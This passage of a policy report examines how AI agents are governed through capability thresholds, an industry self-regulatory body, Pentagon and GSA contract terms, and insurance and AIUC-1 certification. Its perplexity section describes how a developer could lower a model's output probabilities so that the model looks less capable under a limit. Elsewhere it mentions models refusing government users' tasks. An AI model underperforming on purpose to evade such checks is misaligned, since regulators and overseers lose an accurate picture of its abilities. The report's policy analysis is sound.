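Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

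Two models could have the same perplexity even if one could work alone for a day and the other couldn't fix a simple bug. A limit on perplexity would therefore favour companies that get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning. A limit on training calculations, Google's temporary test for membership, would favour companies that get more ability from each calculation. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from a perplexity limit, so the dispute doesn't prove that either chose its position out of self-interest.

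Kaplan's point about gaming is strong because a limit gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 60%, and its developer adjusts the output to lower this to 40%. If the word is still the model's first choice, the model can give the same answer, but the perplexity for that word rises from about 1.7 to 2.5, which makes the model look less capable. Testers could prevent this particular trick by examining the original model, if the company gave them access.

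No score of this kind measures what an agent is allowed to do. A model has the same perplexity whether it drafts emails or controls the shop's bank account. Perplexity might help in deciding when a new model needs more testing, but not in deciding how much supervision an agent needs.

### Would members hold each other to strict rules?

The case for self-regulation is that every company has a reason to make its rivals behave responsibly, because the public and lawmakers may blame the whole industry if one company's agent causes a disaster. *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* (Alexis, 2026) gives this some support. It reported that stories of agents accessing bank accounts had added to the pressure on lawmakers to act. A new law would bind careful and careless companies alike.

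But the chemical industry had the same interest, and its best-known attempt at self-regulation did badly on pollution. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that their trade association required its members to follow. In its early years, members mostly assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

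Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

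Because companies chose whether to belong, members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and still found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. Their companion study, however, found that the programme cut accidents by more than two thirds. This is probably because an explosion hurts the plant's owner at once, while steady pollution mostly hurts the neighbours.

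If the same holds for AI, members may work hard to prevent another public break-in. They would have less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders and rarely make the news, such as an agent rejecting good job applicants.

Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced inspectors, including staff from other companies, to every plant and grades each one. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, but government regulation also became stricter, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO.

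Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) shows how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the government's willingness to shut a plant. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the top executives left.

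| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Planned AI Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Many companies of very different kinds | Every US nuclear operator | Three known founders |
| Competition | Often direct | Little, since most operators had local monopolies | Intense |
| Inspection | Mostly self-assessment | Visits by experts and peers | Certified auditors; testers undecided |
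| Penalties | None explicit | Poor grades, higher insurance costs, pressure on executives | None announced |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Not as part of the programme | Yes | None planned |

The Authority would share INPO's small membership, its technical expertise and its members' fear that one accident could hurt them all. Its certified auditors would give it better inspection than Responsible Care had. But like Responsible Care, it has no announced penalties, and it lacks a regulator like the one that gave INPO's criticism force. Competition also makes it harder for AI companies to cooperate than it was for nuclear operators. A nuclear operator rarely won customers when another company's reactor closed, but Anthropic could win customers if OpenAI delayed a model.

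The penalty would have to be large to outweigh that gain. Suppose a member could earn an extra $400 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, and the Authority would catch it half the time. A fine deters this only if

0.5 × fine > $400 million, that is, if the fine is more than $800 million.

That is about fourteen times FINRA's record fine. Lawsuits and lost trust would also deter the company, so the fine might not have to be so high. But a member of a voluntary body could resign instead of paying, and expelling one of three founders would badly weaken the Authority. Agreements among rivals to delay products or shut out a competitor could also lead to antitrust suits. FINRA has some protection from such suits because the SEC supervises it.

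*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The historical cases support that view when rules are strict and cost members money. The Authority could do better with rules that help every member, such as a common format for incident reports or a procedure for warning rivals about a new attack.

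### Laws that could overtake it

The Authority would start with some legal requirements already in place. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A private reporting rule could require more detail, but it couldn't exempt a company from the law.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In June, OpenAI had wanted federal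 law to override stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would do so.

None of them was law in early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. That makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would still need to sign it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so the Authority could be running well before a federal regulator.

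Foreign governments could regulate first. Australia has announced AI obligations, and an American industry body couldn't exempt its members from them. Companies that sell in several countries might then follow the strictest law everywhere, because one process is cheaper than many. In that case, the Authority would be left to fill in technical details.

A new law could also strengthen the Authority. Congress first let brokers' associations register with the SEC in 1938, but didn't require almost all brokers to join one until 1983. Congress could also make membership of an AI body compulsory and have a federal agency oversee it, which is close to what Google proposed in June. The founders would have an advantage if Congress adopted tests and definitions they had already written.

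## How government purchasing rewards or punishes a position

A government buyer can set a rule by writing it into a contract. Suppliers then accept the term or lose the sale. Those that accept often have to impose the same term on their own suppliers, a practice called *flow-down*, so the rule also reaches companies that never dealt with the government.

Suppose a small firm sells a federal agency Claude-based software for sorting benefit claims. If the contract requires the software to carry out any lawful request, the firm can't comply unless Anthropic agrees or the firm switches to another model. Anthropic may lose a customer over its list of forbidden uses, even though it never bid for the work. A contract can also make oversight stricter. If the agency wants a readable record of every step, the firm will look for a model and tools that can produce one.

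### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

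That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept an *any-lawful-use clause*, a contract term that lets a government buyer use an AI system for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's policy forbids. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

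Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

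Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the government exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. He also barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". But talks continued. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, and the same day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

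OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automating of high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. After criticism, it announced extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

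OpenAI's limit on weapons was narrower than Anthropic's. Its published wording ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by changing its policy. That may be right, but nobody outside the two parties can enforce it. In an internal memo that the California order describes, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". This seems fair for the weapons limit, which adds little to rules the Pentagon already had, but too harsh for the controls on deployment. If those work as OpenAI described, they could give it more practical influence than Anthropic ever had, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had only two written prohibitions to rely on.

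Other vendors also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted them for classified work before the deadline, and Google reportedly followed in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful operational use on its classified networks with companies including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA. Their acceptance is weak evidence of what these companies think about surveillance or weapons, because most of them signed after seeing how refusing had hurt Anthropic.

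### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies excluded under the newer statute, from 2018, must challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March. Its other case, in California, concerned the older statute and the bans announced on social media.

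The first rulings conflicted. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 26 March, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic couldn't have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude in anything except their Pentagon work.

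The final rulings conflicted as well. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that Anthropic didn't meet the older statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked but ruled that it couldn't impose what the order calls a "secondary boycott" on companies that dealt with Anthropic.

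On 25 September 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that it "deemed essential", not for the company's views on regulation. A company that refuses a term on permitted uses can therefore lose the sale, and its refusal can help justify barring it from other suppliers' Pentagon work.

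The judges also emphasised different technical facts. Lin found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Both can be true, because a model can refuse a request even when Anthropic has no access to it. The one refusal that Lin's order examines happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

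CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the court did. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. These are lawyers' expectations, not counts of companies that changed their behaviour, but a cautious contractor could easily follow the advice.

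On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by 20 November, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, also list the case as ongoing that month. The panel's ruling and Anthropic's resulting exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain therefore still appeared to be in effect in early December.

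### Who should decide what the military may do

The government and Anthropic agree that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint, acting within the law. The government also argues that a vendor who forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them. Unlike a president who uses AI badly, Amodei can't be voted out. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

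This second premise is only partly convincing. A limit that both sides agree on in advance is an ordinary term of sale, and a buyer who dislikes it can go elsewhere. But Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. If that is accurate, an officer facing a missile attack might have had to wait for the company's approval, which is much closer to a veto. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

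The government also argued that doubt about whether a tool will work is itself dangerous in a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the government's claim that Anthropic might "pull the plug". Lin's findings undercut the literal claim, but a commander could still reasonably worry that Claude would refuse an order mid-operation or that a contract dispute would interrupt supply. Katsas relied partly on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms covered an operation already under way overseas. According to Lin's order, the dispute began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

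Even if all of these premises are true, they support the government buying from another company, but they don't obviously support Hegseth's original ban, which would have stopped an aircraft-parts maker from using Claude to write its payroll software.

Anthropic made two arguments, which need different evidence. The first was that its models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, given how grave a mistake would be. A developer knows a lot about how its own models fail, and the Princeton findings on agent reliability also support its concern. But the Pentagon tests models too, and it knows more than Anthropic about weapons and battlefields. Models also improve, so this argument supports a limit that the two sides review as the evidence changes, not a permanent ban.

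The second argument was that the law leaves gaps. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to buy phone-location records legally. An analyst might take a week to work out from them which doctor, church and political meetings one person visits, so the agency could track only a few people this way, whereas an AI agent could track millions. Each step might be lawful because lawmakers never expected anyone to carry out all of them on that scale. An any-lawful-use clause would not prevent surveillance that no law prohibits.

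The government can reply that Congress should close such gaps and that a company has no democratic authority to do so. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker one for making a company supply the tool in the meantime, because the government can still buy a rival's model or build its own. The reply would be much stronger if no substitute existed, since the company's refusal would then determine what the military could do. Hegseth's remark about the Pentagon's many other vendors therefore weakens the case for compelling Anthropic, even though it improved the Pentagon's bargaining position.

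An any-lawful-use clause also lets the buyer's own lawyers be the first to interpret "lawful", often in secret, and a court may never review their interpretation. Anthropic's terms would have given the company a say, though the people under surveillance have none under either arrangement.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared contracts that the rest of the federal government can buy through. On 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic, it released a draft clause for AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden the vendor's own terms where the two conflicted.

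The main contractor would also have been responsible for making the model's developer comply, even if the developer had signed nothing. In the benefit-claims example, the small firm would have been liable for Anthropic's usage policy.

GSA's draft banned refusals but specified that vendors did not have to retrain their models, so its effect would have depended on how each company built its safeguards. A vendor that used a separate filter to block requests for profiles of protesters would have had to turn the filter off for government users, while one that had trained the model itself to refuse arguably could have left the refusal in place.

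The draft loosened limits on use but tightened operating controls. Vendors would have had to give agencies a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", and agents would have had to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the licence for a particular order, including its any-lawful-use term, but the draft did not give them that option for the oversight duty. However, vendors would only have had to supply the means of oversight, and the draft did not require agencies to use them.

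GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Civil liberties groups filed joint comments, and contractors objected too. In June GSA published a new draft that narrowed the sweeping licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The draft also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models from American companies. In August the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted more changes (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA objected to other parts, including the treatment of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

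GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes since June, which don't include a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The government can test a model for safety and suspend its use at any time.

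The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause expressly covers agents and still overrides conflicting vendor terms. The override matters less now that the broad licence is gone, because a vendor's ban on a particular use may no longer conflict with the clause. The clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. GSA must still take public comments before it makes the clause permanent, so the licence could return.

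GSA's retreat shows that suppliers can resist a very large buyer when they object together and in public. These suppliers had less to fear than Anthropic did, because commenting on a draft is routine and nobody threatened to bar them from other companies' supply chains. Most also had commercial reasons to object, such as protecting intellectual property, so the retreat is little evidence of how much they cared about surveillance.

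### Buyers that ask for more supervision

Other purchasing rules make oversight stricter. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, provide suitable human oversight, and give people who are harmed a way to appeal.

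These duties apply to an agent whose recommendation largely settles whether someone receives disability benefits, but probably not to one that only drafts press releases. The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each step, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the duties in some cases. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to buy AI on terms that let them meet these duties, so vendors have to supply the necessary documents and controls. GSA's March draft directly required vendors to provide what an agency needed for its impact assessment.

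The budget office's rules on high-impact AI don't cover national security systems, for which the Pentagon has its own policy. The 2023 version of that policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them realistically, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use.

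The directive sets strict procedures but does not ban autonomous weapons. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon that passed every step could therefore be a use of AI that the Pentagon considers lawful but Anthropic forbids.

The word "appropriate" also leaves hard cases open. Suppose an AI system proposes 80 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one after 45 seconds. The research on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that the officer judged each one properly. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover this case either, because a person is formally in charge.

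European public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses that procurement experts prepared with the European Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act and requires the supplier to deliver a system that people can effectively oversee. A city that used these clauses to buy a system for screening job applicants could enforce human oversight through its contract now, a year before the AI Act's duty applies. In the United States, a coalition of local governments that began in San José publishes a template agreement and a fact sheet for AI vendors, giving small cities terms that few could draft alone.

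Large companies do much of this through questionnaires. Before a bank buys an agent, its risk team may ask whether the agent can move money without approval, whether the bank can turn on approval prompts, who can read the logs and how quickly someone can stop the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has published a standard AI questionnaire. If the bank puts the answers into the contract, a false answer is a breach of contract. Otherwise a questionnaire is fairly weak, because vendors describe their own products and a "yes" to "Do you support human oversight?" could mean almost anything.

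Private buyers may also copy clauses from government contracts. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing GSA's requirements for notice before a model changes, access to its successor and tests that the buyer runs itself. A company whose agent is allowed to pay invoices could then repeat its safety tests before the new model handled any payments. Small businesses have almost no bargaining power, and Zava doesn't assume that private buyers have as much as GSA.

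| Purchasing rule | Permitted uses | Operating controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause | Anything lawful | None added by the clause itself | Required in the Pentagon's AI contracts since January |
| GSA's March draft | Any lawful government purpose | Means of human oversight; summaries of an agent's steps | Replaced |
| GSA's final clause | Broad licence dropped in June | Notice of weaker safeguards; government tests; suspension at any time | In effect since October |
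| Budget office's M-25-21 | Most uses, on conditions | Testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses | Excludes national security systems |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous weapons, usually after senior review | Human judgment; realistic testing | Pentagon policy, which the department can change |
| European model clauses | Uses the buyer specifies | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Voluntary |

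### Does a dominant buyer loosen the rules?

The Pentagon case suggests that a dominant buyer loosens oversight. This is true only if the buyer wants looser rules, suppliers cannot refuse, and the concession spreads beyond that buyer's own contracts.

The first condition holds mainly for permitted uses, where outsiders suffer much of the harm from looser rules. Operating controls mostly protect the buyer. An agency doesn't want an agent to delete its records, so it has reason to demand logs, tests and a way to stop the agent. This would explain how GSA could loosen the rules on permitted uses and tighten operating controls in the same nine-page draft.

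Liability affects how much supervision a buyer wants, and it is more likely to make a bank insist on approvals than to make the Pentagon do so. American bank regulators told banks in 2023 that hiring an outside company does not reduce their responsibility for doing the work safely and lawfully. A bank whose agent sends customers' money to a fraudster may have to repay it and answer to its regulator. Federal law bars most damages claims over combat in wartime, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the military's other strong reasons to avoid mistakes, including its own soldiers' lives.

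Whether a supplier can refuse a buyer's terms depends partly on how easily the buyer can replace it. The Pentagon found other companies that accepted its terms, but it could not easily replace every Anthropic model. Lin's order cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, while the designation was in force. A supplier with a clearly better product can keep more of its restrictions, at least until a rival catches up.

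The size of the contract may matter less than the other business a buyer can take away. Suppose a buyer provides a small share of a vendor's income through a $200 million contract, and demands that the vendor give up a restriction. If the vendor expects that giving it up would lose $300 million from other customers and departing staff, it should refuse. But if the buyer can also scare off contractors that spend $1 billion with the vendor, refusing would cost $1.2 billion, and a vendor that cared only about money would accept. Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that it put a high value on the two restrictions or expected the courts to limit its losses.

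The last condition, that the concession spreads, has the least support. Anthropic already had a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for its commercial customers, and other vendors can do the same. OpenAI's agreement doesn't oblige it to let a police force in another country, or a private security company, use its models for surveillance. An any-lawful-use clause also doesn't affect whether a shop's agent asks before paying an invoice. The concession may still spread indirectly if other governments ask for the terms the Pentagon got, or if companies stop announcing limits they might later have to defend in court.

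The claim therefore holds for forbidden uses in the Pentagon's own contracts, but much less well elsewhere. A dominant buyer pushes the rules towards what it wants, and it can want an agent that refuses no lawful request but that it can also watch, test and shut down.

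## How insurers turn oversight into a condition of cover

Insurers reach many more companies than government contracts do. Those contracts bind only the companies that sell to the government, but banks, landlords and large customers often refuse to deal with any company that has no insurance.

An insurer can influence how a customer supervises an agent by refusing cover, attaching conditions or adjusting the price. Suppose the shop owner wants insurance against the agent paying a fraudster. The insurer could decline, agree only if the owner approves every payment above $500, or cover all payments but charge more if nobody approves them. The insurer can refuse without knowing which kinds of supervision work. It needs some idea of what works to set a sensible condition, and it needs to estimate how much each control reduces losses to adjust the price fairly.

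### What insurers refuse to cover

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for losses involving it unless another term excluded them. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional *AI exclusions*, which remove cover for losses caused by AI. One of these, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The form defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code.

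The form would not change the cover of a shop owner whose agent pays a forged invoice, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not money the shop sends to the wrong account. The owner would need a crime or cyber policy for that. But if the agent wrote an advertisement that falsely accused a competitor of fraud, the exclusion would clearly apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if an employee asked a chatbot how to store a cleaning product, followed bad advice and injured a customer with the fumes. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly.

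W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, and for claims that a company had inadequate AI policies or training. A board that supervised its agents carefully would therefore lose the same cover as one that never discussed them. Blanket exclusions like this one give customers no insurance reason to supervise an agent well.

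It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their cover. These reports are compatible, since exclusions can spread quickly and still be in a minority of policies.

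Exclusions in separate policies can leave gaps. An agent that screens job applicants may leak their records, and if it screens badly, a rejected applicant may sue for discrimination and shareholders may sue the directors. A different policy would normally cover each of these losses. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing these policies independently, so none of them may cover the whole loss. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but Fenwick, which advises policyholders, has the same worry.

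### What insurers ask in return for cover

Some insurers sell *affirmative AI cover*, which expressly pays for losses caused by AI, usually on stated conditions. The specialist Armilla, the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer AXA XL offer cover for problems such as models that perform worse than promised or produce false information. Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB define AI as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action", according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026). That definition includes agents. Its breadth helps the customer in affirmative cover but would help the insurer in an exclusion. Fenwick describes affirmative cover as at an early stage and not widely adopted.

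Insurers seldom publish their application forms for AI cover, so interviews with underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price, show what insurers look for more reliably than the exact terms they set. Risk & Insurance reported in May that underwriters look for audit trails and for a person who can override a model's decision when the model drifts from its purpose. Jeff Kulikowski, an underwriter at Westfield Specialty, called human-in-the-loop procedures "a massive benefit and risk mitigator", especially in medical triage and lending.

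A person who can override the agent doesn't have to approve each action, so Anthropic's preferred approach of monitoring with intervention could satisfy that requirement. Kulikowski's other requirement, someone trained to notice when an agent exceeds its task or behaves deceptively, is more demanding. It is also a better thing to ask about, because it concerns what the overseer can detect and not just whether they can stop the agent.

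A customer can lose its cover by answering an application carelessly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over a cyber policy. The manufacturer had stated that it used *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said that the manufacturer had used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. A shop owner who tells an insurer that a person approves every payment, and then switches off the approval prompts, could face the same argument after a fraud.

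### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, links supervision to insurance more explicitly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, wrote the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire.

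A company that sells agents chooses which one to submit for certification. An auditor accredited by AIUC checks the company's documents and controls once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every three months. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate, which an insurer can use when deciding whether to cover the agent.

In July 2026 AIUC sent the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* separates measures that a company "should" take from extra ones it "may" take, and describes some entire requirements as optional. The table shows the parts most relevant to supervision.

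| Measure | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Restrict the agent to approved tools and check each request | Should |
| Limit how often the agent acts and how much it can spend | Should |
| Log and monitor every use of a tool | Should |
| Have a person approve sensitive actions | May |
| Flag high-risk outputs for a person to review | Optional requirement |
| Let users pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional requirement |

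In an April copy of the standard, myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* lists human review as optional, so an agent that pays invoices could qualify even if nobody approves its payments. The standard expects a spending limit more firmly than human review, although it doesn't set an amount. Outside testing is stricter still, and in the same copy myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists quarterly tests of the agent's use of tools as mandatory.

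This puts AIUC-1 closer to the position of companies that want limits enforced outside the model than to Amazon's advice that a person decide on every financial transaction. AIUC's ties to Anthropic are weak evidence that Anthropic influenced AIUC-1, because security companies such as CrowdStrike also asked NIST for limits enforced outside the model. Insurers have their own reason to prefer such limits. An auditor can check a $500 spending cap by trying to send $501, but would find it much harder to tell whether a person reads each request carefully.

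Several well-known vendors have the certificate. Intercom, which sells customer service software, announced that it was among the first to receive it. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry describes AIUC-1 in its entries for the automation company UiPath (*STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*, 2026) and the customer service company Ada (*STAR Registry Listing for Ada*). In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in the registry. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, also obtained insurance for the actions of agents its customers deploy. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

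AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. If other insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC could still gain from certifying more agents.

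AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Board and warned that relying on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence". It also said that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. A buyer who cares about approval should also ask whether the vendor adopted the optional measures.

### What changed after the summer's incidents

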